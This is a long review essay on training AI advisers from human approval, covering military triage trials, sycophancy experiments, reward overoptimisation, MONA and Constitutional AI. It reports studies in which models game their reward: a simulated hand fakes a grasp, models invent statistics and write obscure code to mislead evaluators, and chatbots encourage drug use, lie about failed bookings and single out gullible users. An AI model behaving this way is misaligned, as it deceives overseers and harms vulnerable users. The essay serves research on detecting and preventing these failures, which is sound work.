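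Because the researchers controlled how similar each AI was to the participant, the results are better evidence that similarity causes trust than a survey would be. But if nearly all medics hold much the same priorities, the AI that matches a medic will usually be the one that most medics consider sensible, and they may trust it because its decisions look good, not because the decisions resemble their own. According to the slides, matching changed the AI's alignment by more than the human scores varied, which hints that the medics were fairly alike. Data on medics with unusual priorities could settle the question. If medics who strongly favour their own unit also trust an AI that does so, while their colleagues distrust it, similarity explains the trust. The published results don't report this group separately.

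### Sharing a decision and sharing a reason

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) separately varied whether a chatbot's recommendation and its reasons matched a person's values. The 121 participants, from the US and UK, completed a questionnaire about their values and were then given eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Three chatbots replied to each dilemma. One recommended the option that the participant's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values, one recommended the same option for other reasons, and one appealed to the participant's values to support the opposite option.

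People most often preferred to consult the chatbot that shared their values but recommended the opposite option. They chose it 40% of the time, about 10 points more than the chatbot that shared only their decision and 8 points more than the one that shared both. When they considered giving the chatbots tasks, their preferences shifted by 13 points towards the one that shared both. The share who refused all three, which the medics' forced choice did not allow, rose from 12% for consulting to 38% for letting a chatbot act on their behalf.

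Park and colleagues inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have chosen the "opposite" advice because it was what they wanted to do. The result still matters for a reward based on ratings, because a language model can produce a justification for almost any recommendation. If the triage adviser learned that one doctor cares most about protecting frail patients, it could recommend level 3 for a man with chest pain and say that this keeps a bed free for a frail patient. The doctor could then approve a wrong recommendation because of the reason given for it.

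### Measured priorities and the Geneva Convention

The law of war has a rule that bears on two of the four priorities that In the Moment measured. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention (Centre for International Law, *1949 Geneva Convention I*, 1949) forbids any "adverse distinction" between wounded or sick soldiers based on nationality, political opinions or similar criteria, and allows priority in the order of treatment only for "urgent medical reasons". An early Red Cross commentary, *RC analysis Vol 1*, explains that a wounded soldier must receive the same care "whether he be friend or foe". The customary rule likewise allows distinctions only on medical grounds, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Wounded and Sick Persons*.

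Suppose a medic has two casualties, a soldier from his own unit with an urgency score of 60 and an enemy soldier with a score of 70. If the medic adds 15 points for members of his unit, he treats his comrade first, and so does an AI that matches his affiliation focus. An AI that follows Article 12 treats the enemy soldier first. Based on the programme's evidence, the medic would probably trust the matching AI more, and a reward based on his approval would train an adviser to break Article 12.

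Merit focus can have the same effect. In a demonstration in *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the programme's developers, a car has hit a thief and a passer-by who tried to stop him. Without a setting, the model treats the thief first because his injuries are more serious. Set to strong moral desert, it treats the passer-by first because he has more "moral merit". The Convention wouldn't apply to a street robbery, since it governs armed conflict and Article 13 limits it to members of armed forces and certain people who accompany them. But if the thief were an enemy soldier and the passer-by a friendly one, Article 12 would put the thief first.

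The law leaves room for judgment on the other two priorities. Article 15 requires the parties to search for the wounded and ensure that they get adequate care, but doesn't specify which a lone medic should do first. Article 12 forbids wilfully leaving the wounded without help, but doesn't specify how much danger a medic must accept to reach them. A medic could reasonably want an AI whose judgment on these questions is like his own.

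DARPA's reply to the comparison is that the programme deals only with hard cases. In DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), Turek describes these as decisions made under time pressure and with conflicting values, where trusted people disagree and no correct answer exists. This reply is fair when two patients have equally urgent injuries, because Article 12 then gives neither of them medical priority and the medic has to decide on some other basis. It doesn't cover the thief, whose injuries were worse. Even when injuries are equally urgent, using affiliation to decide is doubtful, since choosing a comrade over an enemy because of his side still looks like a distinction based on nationality. The medic could instead treat whoever he reached first.

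Disagreement among trusted people also doesn't show that a question has no correct answer. Pathologists disagree about borderline biopsies, but nobody concludes that the tissue has no correct diagnosis. Medics might disagree about treating the enemy first because some don't know the rule or don't like it.

However, the programme can measure a priority without recommending it, and its software could follow the law as easily as the medic's priorities. An operator could set affiliation and merit focus to their lowest levels for everyone and match the medic only on priorities the law does not address. This would work like the ethical governor in Arkin's robots. A designer who measured success by willingness to delegate would have no reason to do this unless the medics preferred it.

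The question has become more pressing in the programme's second phase, which began in April 2025. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, an account by one of the developers, describes this phase as extending the work to cybersecurity and aiming for delegation with no human in the loop. If nobody checks individual decisions, the last chance for anyone to catch a bad priority is when a person agrees to delegate, and people tend to favour an AI that shares their priorities, including bad ones.

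### The British trial

British medics, including members of 16 Medical Regiment according to ParaData, took part in a similar trial in October 2025 at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, an announcement by Dstl, the UK's defence science laboratory, says the trial examined merit focus, affiliation focus, and how medics weigh a patient's expected length and quality of life. The medics made decisions first at a desk and then in virtual reality. Afterwards, they reviewed the decisions of a "lead medic", which was actually an AI whose priorities either matched or opposed their own, and said whether they would delegate to it.

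Dstl's question about affiliation was whether a medic would favour someone from a similar military background "with all injuries being comparable". This is closer to a real tie than the case of the thief. The example for merit focus, whether to treat an injured attacker or the victim first, has no such condition.

The researchers didn't tell the medics until afterwards that the lead medic was an AI. This keeps the medics' opinions about AI out of the comparison, so any difference in delegation should come from the priorities. But a medic who agreed to delegate thought he was trusting a colleague, and he might have refused a machine. *A moral Turing test*, a 2026 study of moral judgments, found that people agreed more with justifications they believed a human had written, whatever the real source.

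Dstl's March 2026 account of the trial gave no results and said only that the analysis would inform its continuing research. The trial adds a second group of medics and a better test of opposed priorities, but it has not yet provided evidence that the American findings hold elsewhere.

### Ratings of moral advice

Medics rated decisions about strangers, but other studies have asked members of the public to rate advice, which is closer to how most people use a language model. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared answers from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, with those in "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. In the preprint, as described in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50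 dilemmas. They judged the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. In a separate comparison, people also preferred a GPT model's explanations of moral judgments to those written by ordinary Americans.

This shows that people liked the advice, and the title refers only to "perceived" expertise. A rater who marks an answer as "correct" is reporting that it seems correct to him. If he can't work out the dilemma himself, he has to go by how the answer reads, and if he can, he will tend to mark as correct whatever agrees with his own conclusion. Beating Appiah also doesn't show that the model is right, because nobody has established that Appiah's answers are right.

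People's approval of an ethical answer may depend a good deal on how it is written. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 US adults rated moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by university undergraduates without knowing which were which, and they rated the model's more highly. A published response, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the model's apparent advantage to its style. If that is right, a machine rewarded according to such ratings would be rewarded partly for its writing style.

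Answers that people rate highly can also have serious faults. Maier, a researcher who worked on a study of language models' moral advice, told PsyPost that the models' answers can appear compelling without being sounder, and that the study had found several biases and inconsistencies in them (*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). A rater who sees one answer at a time cannot notice an inconsistency, because it only appears when someone asks the model about the same dilemma twice in different words.

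### Flattering advice and the people who receive it

Dillion and colleagues' raters judged advice on other people's problems, but when people rate advice on their own problems, their approval can reward advice that does harm. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often 11 language models endorse what a user has done. On ordinary requests for advice, the models did so about 48% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The Decoder reports an example in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top reply on Reddit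 said that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up commendable and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

Three experiments then tested the effects of such replies. In two of them, people imagined being a Reddit poster whose conduct other users had condemned, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that conduct. One of these also varied the warmth of the reply, and the other varied whether people thought it came from a human or an AI. In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. A preprint with the same title (2025) reported the live chat and one experiment with imagined conflicts, and the *Science* version adds the comparison of human and AI sources.

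The table gives the estimated effect of an endorsing reply, compared with a critical one, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | People | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined conflict, stated source varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
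| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts but were all in the same direction. People who had read an endorsement were more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. They also thought the advice was better, trusted the AI more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. When people wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement.

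A reward based on the quality ratings would therefore be between half a point and nine-tenths of a point higher for endorsing replies. The other person in the conflict never sees the reply, so they would have no input into the reward. The endorsing replies were also less likely to mention that person or consider their point of view.

Simple warnings may not help much. People gave lower ratings to replies they thought came from an AI, but those replies changed their judgments just as much. A warm tone made no difference to those judgments either. The effect was stronger among people who regarded the source as objective, and participants often described the endorsing AI as "fair" or "honest". A doctor who sees the adviser as neutral could be especially easy to reassure. If he asked it about a patient he had wrongly sent home, an endorsing reply might make him less inclined to call the patient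 back. He would then be surer of his decision when he rated the reply than when he asked.

The experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as mild endorsement. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic. Each participant received only one kind of reply, so the higher ratings come from comparing groups, not from participants comparing both kinds of reply. All the participants lived in the United States, and the researchers recorded what people intended, not whether they later reconciled. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants who became less willing to apologise may not have done anything wrong.

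In the imagined conflicts, the standard for who was at fault was itself a vote by the Reddit community. That vote reflects the approval of people with no stake in the matter, much like Adam Smith's impartial spectator, though a real crowd has its own prejudices. The clearest finding of Cheng and colleagues is that people whose conduct is in question approve of different advice than uninvolved people do. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people who rate the answers to their own prompts.

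### Telling approval apart from correctness

*Discerning What Matters* (2025) uses an analogy with mathematics to explain why matching people's answers is not competence. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. People would also approve of its answers, since they would have given the same ones, although in mathematics someone can check whether the answers are correct.

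In the Moment chose cases with no agreed answer to check against, so it can't show how much medics care about correctness. Suppose a medic's approval of a decision is

$$\text{approval} = b\,S + c\,C$$

where $S$ is 1 if the decision matches the medic's own priorities and 0 if it doesn't, and $C$ is 1 if the decision is right and 0 if it is wrong. The programme provides evidence that $b$ is greater than zero. It provides none about $c$, because $C$ has no value when no answer is correct. The 95% of the variation in trust that similarity leaves unexplained is no help, since it includes differences in how trusting people are as well as chance.

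An adviser trained on the medic's approval learns to copy his mistakes if $b$ is larger than $c$, and to correct them if $c$ is larger. If $b$ is 1 and $c$ is 0.6, for example, a decision that is wrong but like the medic's own earns a reward of 1, while one that is right but unlike his earns 0.6. When the medic's own choice is right, the same decision earns the most whichever number is larger. A hospital or an army that tested its adviser mainly on cases its staff get right would therefore learn almost nothing about whether the adviser copies their mistakes or corrects them.

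The useful cases are those where an outside standard contradicts the rater's own inclination. For example, Article 12 requires medics to treat a badly wounded enemy before a lightly wounded comrade. Medics could rate one AI that follows this rule and another that treats the comrade first. Researchers could then see whether medics who favour their own unit still delegate to the AI that favours it too.

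## Training experiments that use human approval as the reward

The closest experiment to such a test comes from research on driverless cars. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a system on people's ethical preferences, then checked its decisions against a written code that those people were not applying. The system chose the action prescribed by the code less than half the time, though it is unclear how much of this was due to the people's preferences.

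### Unavoidable collisions

The Ethical Decision Head takes control of a car when braking can no longer prevent a collision. It keeps the car on course or swerves left or right. Mbrice and colleagues wrote 200 scenarios, each a list of 40 numbers describing details such as the car's speed, its passengers and the pedestrians in each direction. They used 160 for training and 40 for testing. Under the code in the main experiment, the right action is the one that hits the fewest pedestrians. That means swerving left in 100 scenarios, staying on course in 60 and swerving right in 40.

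The reward adds up three terms:

$$R_{\text{total}} = \alpha R_{\text{base}} + \beta R_{\text{learned}} + \lambda R_{\text{explicit}}$$

$R_{\text{base}}$ contains fixed safety constraints. $R_{\text{learned}}$ comes from a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on people's choices of the more ethically appropriate of two courses of action. $R_{\text{explicit}}$ can penalise casualties directly but is off by default ($\lambda = 0$). The safety term has a weight of $\alpha = 0.3$ and the learned term a weight of $\beta = 0.7$, and the software keeps the learned score between −3 and 3. The learned term can therefore favour one action over another by up to 4.2 points in the total, and the safety term would have to favour the other action by 14 points before weighting to offset that.

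After two million training steps, the system chose the code's action in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). A car that always swerved left would have been right in half of the full set. Mbrice and colleagues then trained the system without human feedback, using only a reward built into its environment, and its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They conclude that people rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most lives, and that the system learned this preference faithfully.

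The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Two people from a college population supplied all the preferences, and Mbrice and colleagues accept that the finding may apply only to them. They also link the result to omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than the same harm from not acting. Omission bias could explain a car that stays on course too often. But the trained system swerved right in some scenarios and never swerved left. A dislike of swerving does not explain that difference unless the raters disliked some feature of the left-hand options. Self-sacrifice is also an awkward fit, because a car that endangered its own passengers to spare pedestrians would do well under a code that counts pedestrians.

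A faulty reward model is at least as likely an explanation. Beside a graph of the rewards, Mbrice and colleagues write that the model overfitted to noise in the raters' preferences, that is, it learned accidents of the data as if they were a pattern. Elsewhere they deny that the behaviour is an artefact of model failure. A tally of how often each rater chose the action that hit fewer pedestrians would help settle this, but the paper doesn't include one.

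The gap between the two versions is also smaller than the 90.3% figure suggests. That figure is the highest point on a training curve. It can't be a score on the 40 test scenarios, where 36 correct answers make 90% and 37 make 92.5%. The training curve with human feedback levelled off near 50%, so the gap between the training curves is closer to 40 points than to 48. The version without feedback also learned from a reward that evidently tracked the code closely. Its success shows that the software can learn the code when the reward reflects it, but not that a car makes better ethical decisions without human feedback. Someone who thinks the code is too crude could accept all the paper's results and still prefer the raters' judgment.

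### Rewards from established models

A designer who distrusts both raters and invented numbers could take the reward from a mathematical model that specialists already use. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025) tried this in *ME* (short for "modelled ethics"), using simulated drones on 20-by-20 grids and no human feedback. The drones had to bring aid to a disaster area, cross a game reserve without disturbing the animals, or carry a defibrillator to someone in cardiac arrest.

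The defibrillator task shows what an established model can add. Rigley and colleagues used a published formula for the chance of survival when the patient waits $t$ minutes:

$$\text{survival} = 0.549\,t^{-0.584}$$

The chance of survival is 55% after one minute, 37% after two, 14.3% after ten and 13.5% after eleven. The second minute of delay therefore reduces survival by 18 percentage points and the eleventh by less than one. A programmer who subtracts 10 points per minute treats both minutes as equally bad.

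For each map, Rigley and colleagues compared the modelled reward with five versions that a programmer had tuned by hand through trial and error. In the game reserve, the drone with the modelled reward disturbed no wildlife on any of the five maps, while drones with hand-tuned rewards often did. In the defibrillator task, the modelled reward only matched the best hand-tuned versions, probably because the shortest route is best under almost any sensible reward. In the disaster task, it relieved more total damage than the average hand-tuned version on four of the five maps, but some hand-tuned versions did better.

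These results favour the modelled rewards partly because the researchers measured success with much the same models. For example, they scored the defibrillator drone on predicted survival, which was also its reward. A single programmer set all the rewards used for comparison, so another might have done better or worse.

Using a model also leaves ethical choices to the designer. The disaster reward multiplies predicted deaths, the number of people affected and the financial damage. If two areas have the same predicted deaths and number of people affected, the one with more expensive damage comes first. Rigley and colleagues also had to shift some rewards below zero to stop the drone from circling valuable squares, a problem similar to the way the virtual dogs could walk in loops to collect praise.

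### The hand that seemed to grasp

Gaming appeared in some of the earliest work on learning from human comparisons. In the project that produced the backflips, the researchers also tried to teach a simulated robot to grasp an object. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it looked as if it was holding it. The evaluators wanted a real grasp, but they saw only a flat image. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

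This is a clear case of what Lang and colleagues later called deceptive inflation, though only an anecdote, since OpenAI doesn't report how often it happened. The remedy was easy because the researchers could see the whole simulated scene and knew what a grasp looks like. A hospital would find it harder to notice that its adviser had learned to make a patient's record look complete.

In another failure from the same project, the reward model was at fault rather than the judge. Christiano and colleagues tried giving all the feedback at the start of training, using simulated judges that followed the game's true score. In the table-tennis game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* explains that the system kept exploring after the feedback ended, so the reward model had to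 estimate the value of situations nobody had judged, and its estimates were sometimes too high. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback throughout training.

### How much optimisation is too much

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quickly this kind of error grows. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model to compare pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models to predict the results. They then optimised language models against the smaller models and tracked the large model's scores.

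That score first rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a system's responses have moved from those it gave before training. The following curves fit the gain in the judge's score when the system picks the best of $n$ drafts and when it learns by reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

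$\alpha$ reflects how fast the score improves at first, and $\beta$ reflects how fast errors in the reward model reduce that improvement. The constants differ between the two curves and are unrelated to the weights in the car's reward. With best-of-$n$, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

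If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2 (invented values), picking the best of 20 drafts gains 1.02 points. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 drafts and falls to 1.16 with 60,000. A hospital with these constants would get most of the benefit from 20 drafts. The reward model's own score keeps rising, so the hospital could not use it to tell when to stop.

Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$n$ formula to data with up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000. They found that larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Larger language models did not overoptimise more than smaller ones. A penalty for moving away from the original responses did not improve the score at any given distance from them, so it had the same effect as stopping early.

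If a reward model's errors were normally distributed and independent of quality, as in the calculation with the adviser's drafts, the true score would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those the reward model trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep favouring longer answers long after the extra length stops helping. Collecting new judgments during training should reduce this problem. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final score.

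The simulated judge is right by definition in this experiment, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge as its main limitation. The curves show how a system can lose a judge's approval by pursuing an imperfect prediction of it, but not what happens when the judge approves of the wrong thing. A real hospital could have both problems at once.

The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons. This study also used a simulated judge, taking GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of true quality.

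More recent models show a similar dependence on data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained Qwen3 reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons judged by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They optimised by choosing or reweighting existing responses, without training a new policy. The best true score they could reach grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. On that curve, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons is reached by about 10,000.

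Aouad and colleagues also made the simulated judge inconsistent, so that about a third of its choices differed from those of a perfectly consistent judge. The best score still grew in roughly the same way. The inconsistent judge still favoured the better response on average, so this result is reassuring about doctors who waver between close cases, but not about a prejudice they share.

### Evaluators who accept more wrong answers

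In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether systems trained this way fool real people. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. People then had three minutes to judge whether each reading answer was correct and ten minutes to judge each program. The 35 people who judged the reading answers were experienced readers, and the 10 who judged the programs were students with Python experience. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

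The reward during training was an automatic stand-in for human approval. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another on users' general preferences between chatbots. For the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the problem's two easiest tests. This rule agreed with a human evaluator (correlation 0.59) almost as well as two evaluators agreed with each other (0.63).

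| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

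Approval went up in every case, but correctness barely improved. In the first row, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, more than the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two options.

Evaluators made more errors after the models were trained because the models had become better at defending wrong answers, not because the evaluators were careless. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after training and wrote slightly more tests. The trained reading model invented statistics that evaluators found convincing, and its arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to follow, so evaluators relied on a few tests of their own, which the code often passed. One such program passed only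 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but every test that its evaluator wrote.

As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models to be correct according to the benchmarks' own answers. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the imperfect reward probably caused the misleading behaviour. The benchmark answers also came from people, but these people had no time limit. Groups of three to five readers chose the answers to the reading questions, and people wrote an average of 34 tests per program.

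The difference may arise because the benchmark answers existed before the model wrote anything, so its arguments could not influence them. More time alone can't explain it, because the people whose verdicts trained the first reward model had no time limit either. A hospital could also set the answers in advance by having doctors assign a level of urgency before they see the adviser's recommendation, then rewarding the adviser for matching it. The adviser would still learn the doctors' mistakes, but it would gain nothing by persuading them.

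The models in this experiment are small and old by 2026 standards, and both tasks concern facts rather than ethics. The evaluators were also new to each problem, whereas a doctor has years of training. But a triage decision takes about as long as evaluators had on the reading task. If the adviser was wrong about 20 patients in 100 and doctors accepted wrong advice at the rates in the first row, they would miss about 8 of the errors before the adviser was trained on human approval and 13 after.

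### Finding the users who can be manipulated

A system can do more damage when it has information about who is judging it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They used other language models to simulate the users because exposing real people to some of the results would be unethical.

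In one setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, such as drug use or violence, and rewarded it for supporting them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. The remaining settings involved political opinions and advice on whether to try something harmful for the first time. The main model had already received safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the settings. Within a few rounds, it encouraged drug use, agreed with extreme political views and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded.

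Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapist's users open to manipulation. Their descriptions suggested they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. These users rewarded harmful encouragement, while the others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The chatbot also targeted these users when their descriptions did not mention gullibility.

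If 2% of users are open to manipulation and harmful encouragement raises their ratings by one point, the average rating rises by only 0.02, so it would hardly reveal the problem. A reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with such a user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no difference between the harmful chatbots and the original model.

Williams and colleagues tried several remedies:

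- They mixed ordinary safety training into each round. In the therapist setting it had little effect even when it made up 75% of the data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so the chatbot looked safer than it was.
- They had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This reduced harmful behaviour in several settings. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead tried to talk users out of the trip, which is harder to detect.

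Reading the chatbot's reasoning was not a dependable safeguard either. When the researchers let it write private notes before answering, it nearly always used them to justify harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. A doctor who asked a similarly trained adviser for its reasons might also get an excuse that seemed sincere.

The experiment shows what training does if some users reward harmful advice. It can't show how many real users would do so, because the researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users. Cheng and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings to replies that endorsed their own conduct, which suggests that at least a mild form of this tendency is common. Similar harmful behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so it is not limited to the original Llama model.

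Williams and colleagues point out that training on paid raters' approval is usually safer in one respect than training on users' approval. A model normally has no information about the rater who will judge a response, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. The triage adviser would be riskier if its input identified the doctor on duty. If one doctor checked every low-urgency recommendation and another approved whatever was well written, the adviser could learn to give careless recommendations only to the second. A hospital could reduce this risk by withholding the doctor's identity from the adviser, although the style of the notes might still reveal it.

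### Where feedback improved behaviour

Training on human judgments works when people can see whether the system has done well. Christiano and colleagues tested it on eight simulated robotics tasks, each with a known true reward hidden from the system. After 700 human comparisons, the system performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. On a walking-robot task, human feedback worked better than simulated feedback based on the true reward, apparently because people were told to prefer a robot that stood upright. The human results come from a single run per task, and one of the researchers supplied the judgments for two of the tasks.

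These are improvements in skill. Evidence of better conduct is scarcer, though choosing higher-scoring responses usually reduced sycophancy in Shapira and colleagues' test. The gains in the robotics tasks and the losses in Wen and colleagues' experiment both seem to depend on whether people can see the mistakes. A person can see a robot fall over in a two-second clip, but can't tell a false statistic from a true one just by looking at it.

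### Rewarding foresight instead of later results

*MONA* (2025) proposes a remedy for gaming that takes several steps. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that come later, so it can reinforce an early action that sets up a misleading result, even if nobody understands why the action pays off. Under MONA, training looks only at the present step, and a judge supplies the foresight. Each action earns

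$$r^I + r^A$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the judge's estimate, based on the action itself, of how much it improves future prospects. Later rewards do not count towards earlier actions.

Suppose the triage adviser suggests which questions the nurse should ask, then recommends a level of urgency. A doctor later rates the recommendation using the record. If the adviser leaves out the question about jaw pain, the record contains less that could contradict its recommendation, and the doctor's rating tends to be higher. The adviser loses one point for suggesting the full list, to account for the nurse's time.

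| Adviser's list | Immediate reward | Doctor's later rating | Total in ordinary training | Doctor's forecast for the list | Total under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | −1 | 6 | 5 | +5 | 4 |
| No question about jaw pain | 0 | 9 | 9 | −4 | −4 |

Ordinary training favours the shorter list because it leads to a high rating, whereas MONA favours the full list because the doctor looks at the questions themselves and foresees that the shorter list will miss heart attacks. The later rating of 9 can still affect how the adviser recommends a level, but it no longer rewards the adviser for keeping the record incomplete.

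The doctor's forecast is essential because the shorter list's harm comes later, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of clickbait. With only the immediate reward, the shorter list would win by 0 to −1. MONA keeps the benefit of looking ahead but has a person do it, and that person can refuse to reward a plan that makes no sense to them.

One disadvantage of MONA is that the adviser may fail to learn good strategies that the doctor doesn't recognise. Suppose an unusual question identified many heart attacks early. Ordinary training on patients' outcomes could discover this by trial and error, but under MONA the adviser would have little reason to keep asking the question until a doctor saw its value. Doctors would also have to spend time judging each step, not only the result. A reward model could make most of these judgments instead, but the adviser might then learn to exploit the model's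 errors.

Gaming within a single step is still possible, though *MONA* describes it as easier to address. A doctor who didn't know that jaw pain can signal a heart attack might forecast a benefit of 2 for each list. The totals would then be 1 for the full list and 2 for the shorter one, and the adviser would learn to leave out the question. It could also learn to describe the shorter list so persuasively that the doctor raised the forecast.

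Many of the failures in these experiments involve only one step, so MONA would not have prevented them. The Ethical Decision Head makes a single decision in each scenario, and Wen and colleagues' reading model gives a single answer. MONA is more likely to have helped in Williams and colleagues' study, where a chatbot advised users on trying something harmful. The chatbot learned to encourage them because those who went ahead enjoyed the experience and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Under MONA, those later ratings would no longer reward the advice. Encouraging someone to start smoking would presumably score badly if a doctor made the forecast, but the chatbot could still learn to do it if the forecast came from a user who expected to enjoy smoking.

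## Training experiments that use self-evaluation as the reward

Under MONA, a doctor has to forecast the effect of every step the adviser takes. If the adviser judged its own steps instead, the doctor would save that time, and the adviser could not increase its reward by flattering the doctor.

How well self-evaluation works depends on what the adviser judges. It could check measured consequences, such as whether a patient it put at level 4 ended up in intensive care. It could grade its recommendation against written principles, such as a rule against making quiet patients wait longer. Or it could report on its own reasoning, such as whether it relied more on the doctor's note than on the vital signs.

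Only measured consequences provide outside information, as in the ethical adaptor's damage check. Grades and reports are still attractive for language models because the models' answers to open-ended questions rarely have consequences that anyone can measure quickly.

### Turning written principles into training data

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a language model to avoid harmful answers without asking people to label any answer as harmful. They worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Their "constitution" was a list of 16 short principles, one of which was to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give.

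They began with a model trained only to be helpful, which will often help with harmful requests too. The first stage has four steps:

1. The model answers a request designed to provoke a harmful reply, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi.
2. The software picks a principle at random and tells the model to criticise its answer accordingly. In the wifi example, the model notes that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
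3. The software tells the model to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against the idea. The model goes through four rounds of criticism and rewriting for each request.
4. The researchers train a fresh model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful request. Another language model, the feedback model, uses a randomly chosen principle to pick the better answer. The researchers record the probability the feedback model assigned to each answer and train a reward model to predict these probabilities. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as it does with human feedback.

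People still had a large influence on the reward, because the reward model learned from about 135,000 human judgments on helpfulness as well as about 183,000 of these machine judgments on harm. The feedback model was separate from the model in training and didn't change, so this is self-evaluation only in a loose sense.

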